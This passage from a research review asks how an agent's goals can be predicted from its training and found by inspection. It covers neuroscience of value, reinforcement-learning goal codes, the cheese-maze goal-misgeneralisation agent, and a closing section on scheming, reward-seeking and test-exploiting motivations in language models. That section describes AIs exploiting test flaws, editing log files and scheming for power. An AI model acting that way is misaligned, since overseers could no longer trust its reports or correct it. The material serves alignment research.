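Such adaptation could distort choices. If offers of juice A range from 0 to 2 drops and offers of B from 0 to 5, then one drop of A and 2.5 drops of B each drive their cells to half the maximum firing rate. If the range of B doubles, it takes 5 drops of B to do the same, so a monkey that simply compared firing rates would now treat one drop of A as worth 5 drops of B. Across 220 sessions in which the team halved or doubled one range, the exchange rate hardly changed, with an average ratio of 1.006 between the two conditions.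 Later stages of the circuit must therefore correct for the adaptation.

This account explains the slopes well, but only after changing the objective and taking the shape of the curve from observation. Someone starting from the information objective would have predicted the wrong shape. Rustichini and colleagues suggest that straight curves may serve another purpose, such as keeping choices consistent, so that an animal that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

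*Efficient coding of subjective value* (Polanía, Woodford and Ruff, 2019) proposes a model in which the brain's noisy internal response to an item carries as much information as possible about the item's value, and the brain then estimates the value from that response by Bayesian inference. The model predicts that when there is more noise, people's ratings of items near the most common value will move away from it, and their ratings of items far from it will move towards it.

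The researchers estimated the spread of values and the amount of noise from two experiments in which 38 and 37 people rated supermarket foods twice. In a new experiment, 24 people saw each food once for 0.9 seconds and once for 2.6 seconds, on the assumption that a shorter look adds noise. The theory had to fit the new results using the estimates from the earlier experiments. The difference between the two ratings followed the pattern it predicted, while models without efficient coding predicted different patterns. But the researchers did not record neural activity, and they had to infer each food's true value to a person from that person's own ratings.

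Both studies assume that the brain assigns values to options. Hayden and Niv dispute this in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*. The usual evidence is that the activity of many neurons varies with an option's subjective value, but they argue that this doesn't show that the function of any neurons or regions is to encode value. Probes that find such activity in artificial networks face the same difficulty.

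### Separating the route from the reward

The value of a state combines where the agent will go with what it wants. The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, keeps the two apart. Let P be a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the agent's current policy, and let r list the reward in each state. Define

M = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹,

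where I is the identity matrix. Each entry of M is the number of times the agent will be in one state if it starts from another, with later visits discounted. The values are then

V = Mr.

Suppose the agent moves from state 1 to state 2 to state 3 and then stays in state 3, with γ = 0.5. If it starts in state 3, its discounted visits there add up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. The table shows M and the value of each state, first when state 3 gives a reward of 1 per step and then when state 2 does instead.

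| Starting state | Visits to state 1 | Visits to state 2 | Visits to state 3 | Value if state 3 is rewarded | Value if state 2 is rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

When the reward moves, only r has to change, and the agent can compute the new values from its existing M. An agent built this way would satisfy the fourth premise, because r is a separate variable that encodes the agent's goal. The values reveal less about the goal, because they are the same for both rewards in states 1 and 2. Someone who read them only in those states could not tell which state the agent was pursuing.

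The separation is incomplete because M depends on the policy. In the earlier corridor of five cells, an agent that has always walked right to reach food in cell 5 has an M with no visits to cell 1 from any other cell. If the food moves to cell 1, cells 2 to 5 therefore all get a value of zero. Only an agent already in cell 2 could tell that cell 1 was worth entering. After a large change of goal, the agent has to relearn where it will go as well as which cells are rewarding.

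In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) question whether states and rewards can be separated even in principle. The successor representation starts from a fixed list of states and adds a reward to each. In their framework, the goal determines what counts as a state. Someone who only wants to reach the park can treat all routes there as the same, but someone who also wants coffee on the way has to distinguish routes that pass the café from routes that don't. On this view, an inspector might find an agent's goal in the distinctions its network makes rather than in a separate list of rewards.

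### The features that value learning should produce

Most deep reinforcement learning agents have no built-in M or r. They learn features, which are the activities of a hidden layer, and compute value as a weighted sum of them. For the three-state chain with a reward in state 3, a single feature with activities 0.5, 1 and 2 is enough. This feature combines M and r, and rescaling it cannot produce the values for a reward in state 2. An agent that has to predict values for both rewards needs two features, but these can be any two linearly independent mixtures of the two value functions.

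In 2019, Marc Bellemare and colleagues turned the choice of features into a normative problem. Given a limited number of features, they looked for those from which a weighted sum could best approximate the value functions of all possible policies, judged by the worst case. In 2021, Clare Lyle and colleagues analysed how value learning itself shapes features. In a simple version of their analysis, where the value of each state can change freely, the error e in the values shrinks according to

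de/dt = −(I − γP)e.

If multiplying a pattern of errors across the states by P only scales it by a number k, the pattern decays at the rate 1 − γk. With γ = 0.9, an error that is the same in every state (k = 1) decays at a rate of 0.1. An error that flips sign at every step (k = −1) decays at a rate of 1.9, which is 19 times faster. The patterns that decay most slowly are also the ones M amplifies most, because it multiplies each pattern by 1/(1 − γk). An agent that learns many value predictions should therefore develop features that vary smoothly along its usual paths.

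These features describe how the agent moves through its environment, and the reward enters mainly through the weights that combine them. Real networks are also more complicated, because changing the value of one state changes the values of others. A test by Dabney and colleagues is consistent with the broad idea that more predictions produce richer features. They trained two agents on the video game Ms. Pac-Man, one to predict average future reward and one to predict its distribution, then froze both networks. A linear decoder could reconstruct the game's images much better from the second agent's last layer. The test did not examine what the agents encoded about their goals.

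### A goal code derived first and then built in

Some agents receive a new goal in every episode, often as an image of the situation they should bring about. In *Dual Goal Representations*, Park, Mann and Levine (2025) set two requirements for the best encoding of such a goal. It must contain enough information for an optimal policy, and it must ignore irrelevant differences, such as noise in the image.

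They propose representing a goal by its distance from every state, measured in steps along the shortest route. In the five-cell corridor, the code for cell 5 is (4, 3, 2, 1, 0), and the code for cell 1 is (0, 1, 2, 3, 4). The agent can reach its goal by always moving to the neighbouring cell with the smallest number. If a door joins cells 1 and 5, the code for cell 5 becomes (1, 2, 2, 1, 0), and an agent in cell 2 correctly turns left. Unlike the successor representation, this code does not depend on the agent's past policy, but it does change with the layout.

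Park and colleagues prove that the code is sufficient and free of noise, provided that each image shows enough to identify the underlying situation. A plain label for that situation, such as "cell 5", would also meet both requirements. The argument for using distances is that they make learning easier and help the agent with unfamiliar goals, which has to be tested by experiment.

To build the code into an agent, the team first trained a network on recorded behaviour to estimate the value of each state s for each goal g. The network computed this value as the dot product of two vectors, ψ(s)·φ(g). Because value falls with distance, φ(g) has to carry information about how far the goal is from every state. The team then gave the policy φ(g) instead of the raw goal, which improved performance across 20 simulated tasks in which robots moved around or handled objects.

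The result shows that the code is useful, but not that agents would discover it by themselves. Even with this design, training does not uniquely determine the numbers in φ(g), because ψ can undo any invertible linear map of φ. An inspector would still know where to look for the goal, but only because the designers chose where to encode it.

### Memory as the gradient of value

In *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) derived what an agent should keep in memory and then checked whether trained agents keep it. They argue that an agent that can't observe everything needs only the part of its belief state that its best action depends on, rather than the full belief state, which is the usual answer.

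Their argument uses Pontryagin's minimum principle, a classic result in control theory. Suppose the state x of a system changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the agent's push, and the agent pays a running cost of q(x) + c(u). Let V(x) be the lowest total cost still to come. The co-state λ is the gradient of V, which measures how much the remaining cost would rise if x increased slightly. The best push at each moment is the one that minimises

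c(u) + λ·g(x)u.

Suppose an agent controls the velocity u of a point at position x on a line, with a running cost of x² + u². The lowest possible remaining cost is V(x) = x², so the co-state is λ = 2x. The best velocity minimises u² + 2xu, which gives u = −x. At x = 3, the co-state is 6, so starting 0.1 further out adds about 0.6 to the remaining cost. λ contains everything the agent needs to know about the future to choose u.

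Along the best path, the co-state changes according to

dλ/dt = −∇q(x) − Aλ,

where A depends on the state and the push but not on λ. The right-hand side is therefore a constant plus a multiple of λ, however nonlinear the system is. Several types of recurrent cell, the part of a network that updates its memory, have an update rule of this form. Leeftink and colleagues prove that such a cell can carry an exact linear copy of the co-state and act optimally, if its weights match the system and the agent observes the full state. When the agent observes only part of the state, they have an exact result for linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. The memory then holds the co-state for the agent's best estimate of where the system is.

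They tested six cell types on the FitzHugh–Nagumo system, a simplified model of a nerve cell in which a voltage v and a second variable w oscillate endlessly if left alone. The agent observes only the voltage and has to bring both variables to zero by pushing on the voltage with a strength between −1 and 1. They computed 500 optimal trajectories with their co-states, and separately trained ten agents of each type by reinforcement learning, each with 64 memory units. They started these agents from the same points as the optimal trajectories and fitted a linear probe to predict the optimal co-state from the agents' memory, using 80 percent of the trajectories for fitting and the rest for testing.

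A high probe score for the co-state would not by itself show that an agent's memory holds more than the state. In the example of the point on a line, λ is twice x, so a probe could read the co-state from any memory that tracked the position. In the FitzHugh–Nagumo system the relation is curved, but a linear fit from the true state to the co-state still reaches an R² of 0.870. This is the ceiling for a memory that holds only a perfect copy of v and w. The team recalculated the ceiling for each agent because each one visits slightly different states.

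| Cell type | Update has the co-state form | R², reward only | Above or below ceiling | R², with added loss | Above or below ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | No | 0.727 | −0.140 | 0.932 | +0.066 |
| GRU | No | 0.870 | +0.003 | 0.950 | +0.088 |
| minGRU | Yes | 0.885 | +0.024 | 0.915 | +0.055 |
| minLSTM | Yes | 0.864 | +0.003 | 0.920 | +0.060 |
| LRU | Yes | 0.865 | +0.008 | 0.867 | +0.033 |
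| S6 | Yes | 0.909 | +0.049 | 0.920 | +0.060 |

When the agents trained on reward alone, only S6 was more than two standard deviations above the ceiling. The other three cells with the right form of update stayed close to the ceiling, so they did not carry the co-state even though they could.

During training, a second network, the critic, estimates the value of the agent's situation. The added loss penalises the squared difference between a linear readout of the agent's memory and the gradient of the critic's estimate, so it directly trains the agent to carry that gradient in memory. This loss raised the scores of every cell type except the LRU clearly above the ceiling. The GRU scored highest even though its update has the wrong form, and Leeftink and colleagues conclude that the training objective matters more than the cell type.

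Even a score above the ceiling doesn't prove that the memory holds the co-state itself. With 64 units, it could hold v, w and some nonlinear functions of them, which a linear probe could combine into a better estimate of the co-state than v and w alone allow. A more informative test would be to change the part of the memory that the probe reads as the co-state and check whether the agent's pushes change as the formula requires.

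Reward alone may have done so little partly because an agent can push well in this task even if its memory lacks much of the information the probe is meant to find. The penalty for a push of strength u is 0.05u², so the best push is −10 times the first component of the co-state, within the limits of −1 and 1. Once that component is above 0.1 or below −0.1, the agent should push as hard as it can, and the component's exact size doesn't affect the push. The second component matters only for how the first will change.

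Training may also have stopped short of the optimum. The added loss raised the total reward for a simulated running cheetah, whose velocities the agent could not observe, and for two simulated humanoid robots, though only slightly for S6 on the humanoids. No extra loss could have improved on the best policy, so training on reward alone had not found it, and the second premise failed for ordinary training in these tasks. The theory is also less secure in these tasks because the value function may have no gradient at some moments, such as when a foot hits the ground.

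Leeftink and colleagues prove that a memory could represent the co-state and that this would be enough for optimal control. To predict that a trained agent does represent it, a theorist would also have to show that agents with other kinds of memory would earn noticeably less reward, and that training comes close enough to the optimum for the difference to matter. Even then, the prediction would not tell us where the agent represents its goal. The agents in the FitzHugh–Nagumo task always had the same target, and the co-state combines that target with the system's dynamics and current state, so a memory could encode the co-state perfectly without a separate variable for the target.

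## Maze and puzzle agents: forecasts of their goals and what inspection found

In early 2023, researchers asked people to forecast what goals a trained agent had and how its network encoded them, then released what they had found by inspecting the network. The agent controls a simulated mouse that runs through mazes to reach a piece of cheese. Its network learned whatever it encodes about goals through ordinary training, unlike agents that were built with goal codes derived by theorists.

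### Cheese in one corner

Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained the agent to study goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Its network has about 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The agent has no memory, and at each step it receives a picture of the whole maze and moves up, down, left or right, or stays put. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner, and reaching the cheese gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct path connects any two squares.

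The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 random mazes, all with the cheese somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. An agent could earn the full reward in these mazes by always going to the cheese, or by heading for the top right first and then looking for the cheese. An agent that only went to the corner square would do worse, since the cheese is usually a few squares away from it. The reward therefore rules out the simplest version of "top right" but can't distinguish a pure cheese-seeker from an agent that combines the two goals.

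The first two of the argument's four premises hold reasonably well here. The reward and the training mazes are documented, and a network the team retrained in the same way reached the cheese in almost every training episode. The third premise is the problem, because agents that do equally well in the training mazes can behave differently when the cheese is elsewhere.

### What people forecast

Alexander Turner supervised the team that inspected the network. Shortly before the results came out in March 2023, he published a questionnaire, *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, under the pen name TurnTrout. It described the training and asked readers to post probabilities before looking at anyone else's. The team was testing shard theory, which holds that reinforcement learning produces many separate influences on an agent's decisions, called shards, each active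 in particular contexts.

Three of the options concerned internal goals, and their probabilities had to add up to 1. The network might have a "single mesa objective" that it "plans" over, where a mesa objective is a goal that a trained system has acquired for itself. It might have "several contextually activated goals". Or it might have "something else weirder" than either. Five readers gave these probabilities:

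| Reader | One objective it plans over | Several contextual goals | Something stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| B | 0.5% | "depends on your definition" | 99% |
| C | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| D | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| E | 80% | 15% | 5% |

The first four readers thought a single objective was unlikely but disagreed widely about the alternatives. Reader A had already discussed the results with the team and admitted to being a little "spoiled". Reader E's answer is undated and may have come after the results.

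In their written answers, readers agreed more about behaviour. Several expected the agent to head for the top right by default and divert to cheese that was close enough. Reader A guessed that the cheese's influence would drop sharply at about five squares, and that straight-line distance would matter rather than walking distance. Reader D was 90 percent confident that the agent would be more likely to take cheese when it was closer in a straight line to the top-right square.

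The questionnaire made forecasting easier than it would be in practice, because readers only had to judge possibilities that a real forecaster would have to think of. The people who wrote the questions already knew many of the answers, since the team had finished its first round of experiments. One question was how likely the network was to store some influences on its decisions in an obvious form, such as "a positive activation representing where the agent is 'trying' to go". The team had found something very close to this. Readers' answers ranged from 15 to 99 percent, and both extremes came from reader B, who gave 99 percent if detecting the cheese in an early layer counted and 15 percent if only activity late in the network did.

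Turner promised to publish the team's own answers in a retrospective, and he has described two of his own forecasts elsewhere. Before seeing how the agent behaved in new mazes, he predicted it would tend to go to the top-right block and search for cheese more strongly once there. Before the project began, he also proposed testing whether straight-line distance to the cheese affects the agent after allowing for walking distance.

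The second forecast distinguishes shard theory from the simpler view that the agent maximises discounted reward. If it does, only the number of steps to the cheese should matter, because cheese just behind a long wall is no easier to reach for being nearby in a straight line. But in training, the mouse usually made its last moves towards cheese that was close both in steps and in straight-line distance, so an agent shaped by those moments might respond to either kind of closeness.

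### When the agent goes to the cheese

When the cheese can be anywhere in the maze, the agent sometimes walks to it and sometimes passes it on the way towards the top right. The most informative mazes have a decision square, where the path to the cheese splits off from the path to the corner. In the team's first analysis, the agent reached the cheese in 69.1 percent of these mazes, so always guessing "cheese" would be right 69.1 percent of the time. A regression on four distances was right 83.3 percent of the time, which eliminates a little under half of the errors made by always guessing "cheese". Some errors are unavoidable because the agent picks its moves partly at random.

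Three of the four distances had the effect the team expected. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was far from the top-right square, many steps from the decision square, or far from the decision square in a straight line. The team also expected the agent to pursue cheese less when the decision square was far from the top-right block, because such mazes look less like the training mazes, but the regression gave the opposite result.

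A reader warned that this could be a statistical artefact. When the inputs to a regression are strongly correlated, it can give one of them too much weight and another a compensating weight of the wrong sign. The team redid the analysis with this in mind and reported the results in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of the 5,239 mazes they used. The distance with the wrong sign predicted nothing by itself, so they dropped it. The other three predicted the outcome correctly 82.4 percent of the time.

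Of these three, the distance from the cheese to the top-right square matters most. Without it, accuracy falls to 75.9 percent. There is also good evidence that walking distance matters. When the team edited mazes by hand to lengthen the walk to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances, the agent became much less likely to go to the cheese.

Turner's forecast about straight-line distance fared less well. The two distances from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.89, so it is hard to tell their effects apart. Accuracy falls only from 82.4 to 81.7 percent without the straight-line distance, and in a second batch of 10,000 runs the team found no loss at all. Edits that changed only the straight-line distance were hard to make and gave mixed results. (One table in the paper even shows a positive effect for this distance, but this is probably a misprint, since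 the team's earlier write-up gives the same number with a minus sign.)

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks that differed only in the size of the block where the cheese could appear. Mini and colleagues repeated the regression on 13 networks, including the original. In all 13, the agent was less likely to reach the cheese when the walking distance or the distance from the corner was greater. The coefficient for straight-line distance was exactly zero in three networks, within 0.05 of zero in two more, and positive in one. The paper still concludes that visual closeness activates the pursuit of cheese, though it is more cautious in the appendix. Turner later said that he should not have made this a headline result. His forecast may be right for the network he studied, but it does not hold reliably even for networks trained in nearly the same way.

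### A map of the cheese

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that roughly preserves the layout of the picture, for a total of 32,768 activations. The team moved the cheese and found eleven channels in which a patch of activity moved with it. In channel 55, for example, the activations are positive around the cheese and mostly negative elsewhere.

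To test whether the agent uses these channels, Mini and colleagues replaced the channels' activity with activity from a different maze. If the channels pass only the cheese's location to the rest of the network, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely move at the decision square in 11 percent of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40 percent when it was in a different place.

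The result was weaker when averaged over every open square. For the channels that seemed to track the cheese, the action probabilities changed by 0.88 percent when the cheese was in the same place and by 1.26 percent when its place was random. For eleven other channels, chosen at random, the figures were 0.60 and 0.54 percent. The cheese's location therefore mattered only for the channels that seemed to track it, but those channels also affected behaviour in other ways. Turner had expected a clearer contrast.

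The best-known result came from changing a single activation in channel 55, which normally peaks at about 0.6 where the cheese is. When the team set an activation elsewhere in the channel to 5.5, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and walked to the corresponding part of the maze. Turner had a hunch that this would work, but he tried it before writing down a forecast.

The edits gave only partial control over the mouse. Mini and colleagues measured this control as the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path to the target. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, it averaged 0.647 with the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 with a smaller edit to all eleven channels. If every move had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move or pause only about 1 percent of the time, though it could still arrive later. Moving real cheese to the target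 worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the team did not find. The edits also worked less well in larger mazes and for targets far from the path to the top right.

The team also made the agent ignore cheese. They recorded the agent's network activity with the mouse at its starting square, once with cheese in the maze and once without, and called the difference the cheese vector. They subtracted this vector from the activity at every step. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03, and the agent mostly kept heading towards the top right.

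Subtracting the vector seems to keep the agent from detecting cheese at one location, rather than weaken a general desire for cheese. In many mazes, though not all, the agent then behaved just as it did when there was no cheese. The vector worked in another maze only if the cheese there was within about two squares of its position in the original maze. Adding the vector did not make the agent seek cheese more.

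### Where the cheese is, and whether to go there

The paper calls the eleven channels goal representations, and they pass the earlier tests of decoding and causal use. But like a belief state, they mainly represent a fact about the maze. If an agent were trained to avoid cheese, the same edit would drive it away from the marked spot.

The swapping experiments support this reading. When the team copied in activity from mazes with cheese near the top right, the agent went to that spot, but with activity from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, it usually went to the top right instead. The agent responded to the copied cheese signal much as it responds to real cheese, pursuing it in some places and passing it by in others. The channels do not show how the network selects between the cheese and the corner, which a forecast of the agent's goals would also have to cover.

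A second vector came closest to controlling the other goal, going to the top-right corner. To compute it, the team altered each maze so that the mouse could reach a point further up in that corner, then subtracted the network's activity for the original maze from its activity for the altered one. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to go to the top right. Subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there, so this vector did not control its goal in both directions either. Adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects at once, which surprised the team because the network had never trained with such additions.

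"Top right" may also misdescribe the agent's goal when it ignores the cheese. In several mazes, it settled well below the corner. The team had expected a cheese goal and a corner goal, so they at first dismissed these mazes as exceptions. They later called this a mistake and concluded that the agent's goals are richer than those two.

Later experiments put the same network in a maze with no inner walls and no cheese. The agent headed clearly for the top-right corner only when it was near an edge or another corner, and in the middle it showed no consistent direction. Adding cheese changed the agent's moves near the cheese but had little effect farther away. Yet a probe could detect from almost any layer whether the maze contained cheese, wherever the agent was. Someone who relied on the probe alone would therefore overestimate how much the cheese influences the agent's moves.

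### Which forecasts held

The forecasts about behaviour were mostly right. The agent tends to go towards the top right and to turn aside for nearby cheese, as Turner and several readers expected. Reader D was right about the distance from the cheese to the top-right square. Reader A's guess of a sharp drop at about five squares fits the experiments without walls, where the effect of the cheese on the network's later layers had mostly faded about four squares away along the diagonal. But reader A was wrong to expect that walking distance would not matter.

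Another reader was 80 percent confident that the team could send the mouse anywhere in very small mazes by editing less than a tenth of the activations, and 75 percent confident that the team could not easily send it to the top left or bottom right of very large mazes. The team did not measure success in these terms, but its results tend to support both forecasts.

Most readers also predicted well how far the team could suppress cheese-seeking without making the agent much worse at reaching the corner. They put the probability of a cut of at least half at 85 to 92 percent, and of a cut of at least 90 percent at 50 to 70 percent. The fall from 0.81 to 0.03 is a 96 percent cut, but it measures a single choice at the decision square, not how often the agent reaches the cheese.

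The question about internal goals is much harder to score. The paper concludes that the network pursues "multiple, context-dependent goals", which matches the second option, "several contextual goals". But an agent that drifts to a spot below the corner, and has no clear direction in an open room, might count as "something stranger". The readers' Brier scores depend heavily on which option is judged correct. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the truth, so it runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst, and equal probabilities for all three options score 0.67. If "several contextual goals" is correct, reader C scores 0.26 and reader D 1.14. If "something stranger" is correct, C scores 0.86 and D 0.14. Without a rule fixed in advance for telling these options apart, either reader could claim to have made the better forecast.

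Very few readers derived their answers from the objective and constraints. Those who did had the most success predicting how the network represents the cheese's location. One pointed out that the agent needs to know where the cheese is, and that its distinct colour makes it easy for a convolutional network to detect. This reader gave an 80 percent chance that a probe could read the cheese's exact location from some layer. The same reasoning suggests how the location is stored. Convolutional layers preserve the layout of the picture, so the natural way to store it is as a patch of activity at the cheese's position. In this network, the architecture and the task together made the map of the cheese fairly predictable, but they gave much less guidance about how the agent would weigh the cheese against the corner.

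### Does the agent optimise anything?

Turner also concludes more generally that the network does not represent a reward internally and optimise it, and he has offered to bet on this. He said this in a dispute over a theoretical argument about power-seeking, based on the assumption that a trained agent learns some goal compatible with its training reward. One critic replied that a policy can be optimal for a reward without containing any part that computes that reward.

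The network has an output that estimates value, which helped to train the policy. Turner noted that Langosco and colleagues had already found mismatches between such estimates and the agent's choices. The critic did not think this mattered, since the agent might act consistently with some other value function. By analogy, the critic said, an object obeys the conservation of momentum even if someone labels it with the wrong momentum.

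Turner accepted that one can always find a reward function that fits an agent's behaviour afterwards, but objected that this does not help predict the behaviour. Countless reward functions agree with the real one whenever the cheese is in the top-right block, including one that rewards the agent for sitting in the bottom-left square whenever the cheese is anywhere else. Most of these functions would not lead the agent to the cheese or the top right in a new maze. If the agent had learned one of them at random, its actual behaviour would be a remarkable coincidence.

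This is a good objection to treating all compatible rewards as equally likely, but a theorist doesn't have to treat them that way. One who expected networks to learn simple goals would have ranked "cheese" and "top right" near the top. The defender of the power-seeking argument conceded that compatibility with training is not enough to predict where an agent will go, but also fairly objected that Turner's alternative relies on an undefined notion of "motivations". "The agent will be drawn to things that went along with reward" was a useful guide for this maze, but it doesn't specify which of those things will matter most or how the network will encode them.

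The other dispute is whether the result would hold for a stronger agent. One reader of the team's reanalysis argued that this network was too weak for us to learn much from it, and that as agents improve, "it is trying to find the cheese" becomes both the simpler description and the more accurate one. The reader proposed training DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment, on the same mazes, and would have bet at even odds that it would reach the cheese in more than 90 percent of the test mazes. The reader gave about a 20 percent chance that it would do so in more than 99 percent. Turner would have been somewhat surprised by the first result and very surprised by the second.

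Turner answered that the network is not weak at its task. It reaches the cheese in nearly every training maze, and so does a version with a quarter as many channels in each layer. He also thought a network of this type would have difficulty learning to search explicitly for the best path. If he is right, the mixture of goals comes partly from the architecture, and a different architecture might produce a different mixture from the same reward and mazes.

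The sister networks offer the best evidence on this question because they shared the same architecture and reward but differed in where the cheese could appear during training. Those trained with cheese only in the corner square, or only in the top-right two-by-two block, did not pursue cheese outside the top-right five-by-five block. For the network trained with a fifteen-by-fifteen block, the same reader predicted that it would reach the cheese more than 95 percent of the time. Turner agreed that the original results supported this, though he found a few videos in which the network did not go to the cheese. In many of the mazes, a block of that size covers every square, so these tests involve little that is new to the network.

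More varied training therefore brought the agent closer to a pure cheese-seeker without any change in its size or design. This result supports both the reader's expectation that the corner goal would fade under slightly different training and Turner's view that what an agent pursues depends on what accompanied reward during training. The range of places where the cheese appeared was more useful for forecasting the agent's goal than the reward was.

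### Looking for plans in Sokoban

The maze agent has no memory, so it has to work out each move from the current picture alone. An agent that plans ahead might represent its goals differently, since it needs a way to compare possible courses of action. Researchers often study this with Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse until each one is on a marked square. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless move can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

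Garriga-Alonso (2023), of the research organisation FAR AI, was trying to reproduce a recurrent network that DeepMind had trained to play Sokoban in 2019. Before looking inside such a network, Garriga-Alonso guessed in a December 2023 talk, *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, that it holds several candidate plans, each with an evaluation of how well it serves the objective, and that probes could read both the plans and the evaluations.

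The guess drew on the known finding that the network solved more puzzles if the experimenters made it wait for up to ten steps at the start, blocking its moves while it kept processing the same picture. It had never trained with such pauses. Garriga-Alonso took this as a sign that the network improves its choice of actions step by step, which is probably how planning would appear in its behaviour.

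But the benefit of waiting doesn't show that the network forms several plans or evaluates them. The network could start with one rough plan and repair it a little at each step, without ever computing a value for the plan. To test for a plan, researchers could train a probe to predict, from the network's activity at the start of a puzzle, which way the agent will later push each box. They could then change that activity and check whether the agent pushes the box the other way. To test for evaluation, they would separately need to raise the value the network appears to assign to a rejected plan and check whether the agent then adopts it.

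The agent's evaluation of its plans would reveal the most about its goal. Every Sokoban puzzle has the same aim, so a network can learn to produce good plans without representing what makes them good. A probe that found only the plan would let an inspector predict what the agent was about to do, but not what it would do in a game with the same boxes and a different way to win.

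## Language models: which motivations training selects, and how they might be encoded

The maze and Sokoban agents each trained on one task with one reward. A large language model goes through several kinds of training with different objectives, and its developers choose between versions along the way. This makes it hard for a theorist to write down the objective, the data and the constraints, as the first premise requires.

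### Three pressures and no common formula

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict a vast amount of text. In later reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automated test or another model, scores its attempts at tasks to determine its reward. Developers also evaluate the trained versions, change the training if they dislike the results, and decide which version to release.

A theorist can combine the first two pressures on paper. Let π₀(a) be the probability that the model gives response a before reinforcement learning, and π(a) the probability afterwards. In one common form of this training, the objective is to maximise

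E[r(a)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here r(a) is the reward for response a, E is the average over the trained model's responses, and KL measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ. The number β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. The best possible result is

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β).

Suppose that exploiting a flaw in a test earns 1 point more than solving the problem properly, and β is 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of the exploit by exp(5), or about 148. If the model used the exploit 1 percent of the time before training, it will use it 60 percent of the time afterward. If it used the exploit once in a million attempts, the rate will rise to only about 0.015 percent. We therefore can't predict much from the reward without knowing π₀, and the only complete description of π₀ is the pretrained network itself, whose billions of weights aren't in a form that a theorist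 can use.

The formula also assumes that training reaches the optimum, but in practice training can only strengthen responses that the model tries. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the same point about motivations, since a motivation that the model doesn't act on never affects the reward. The research group Geodesic uses a toy model to study how a model's starting point affects reinforcement learning, and one effect it describes is "the rich get richer".

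Nobody has a formula for the developers' choices. If a version of the model cheats on tests, they may change the reward and train again. They may train a model on one objective, then on another, and then decide whether to release it, so there is no reason to expect the released model to be near the optimum for any of these criteria.

### Motivations that bring about their own selection

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) try to forecast motivations without a complete formula. They divide an AI into cognitive patterns, which are computations inside it that influence its actions, sometimes only in certain contexts. Training selects a pattern if its behaviour causes training to give it more influence. A motivation, or "X-seeker", is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to some outcome X.

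They draw the process as a causal graph, here for an AI that writes code. Its actions affect whether the code passes the tests and how highly another model rates it. These two results make up the reward. The reward determines how much training strengthens the patterns behind the actions, and so how much influence those patterns have once the AI is in use. That influence affects later outcomes, such as how much power the AI gains or, in a stock example, how many paperclips exist.

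To judge how well a motivation fits the training, a forecaster places X on the graph and asks whether pursuing it also increases the pattern's later influence. The answer can depend on what the AI is able to do. Suppose X is a high reward figure in the log files. An AI that can raise the figure only by passing tests will also raise the reward used in training, so training will strengthen the motivation. An AI that can edit the log files may change the record without earning any reward. Three kinds of motivation fit as well as possible under this graph:

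- **Fitness-seekers** pursue their own influence after training, or something that closely causes it. Reward-seekers, which pursue the reward itself, are the best-known example.
- **Schemers** pursue a later consequence of having influence, such as a long-term goal that requires power. They seek reward during training because it helps them reach that goal.
- **Kludges** are bundles of narrower motivations, such as passing tests and pleasing the rating model, which together happen to earn the maximum reward.

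Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that other simple motivations closely tied to selection fit training as well as reward-seeking does. Wanting only to write correct code fits less well, because an AI with that motivation loses reward whenever a test contains a mistake.

This is degeneracy at the level of motivation, so which motivation emerges depends on other considerations, which Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors. Simplicity may favour fitness-seekers and schemers, since one general motivation can replace many special rules. Counting favours schemers, because there are many possible long-term goals and almost all of them would give an AI a reason to earn reward. Speed favours kludges, because following a habit takes less computation than working out what will be rewarded. The priors can also outweigh selection. For example, many current models probably finish training without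 adopting some forms of cheating that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them.

Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to Bayesian updating, with the priors as the starting odds and selection as the evidence. But they give no numbers for the priors, and different priors favour different motivations, so the model mainly helps a forecaster organise the arguments. It also assumes that one unchanging graph can represent the training pressures. They say the model won't help much if each training step depends heavily on what the AI has already learned. For example, an AI penalised early on for a crude form of cheating may never try a subtler form that would have been rewarded.

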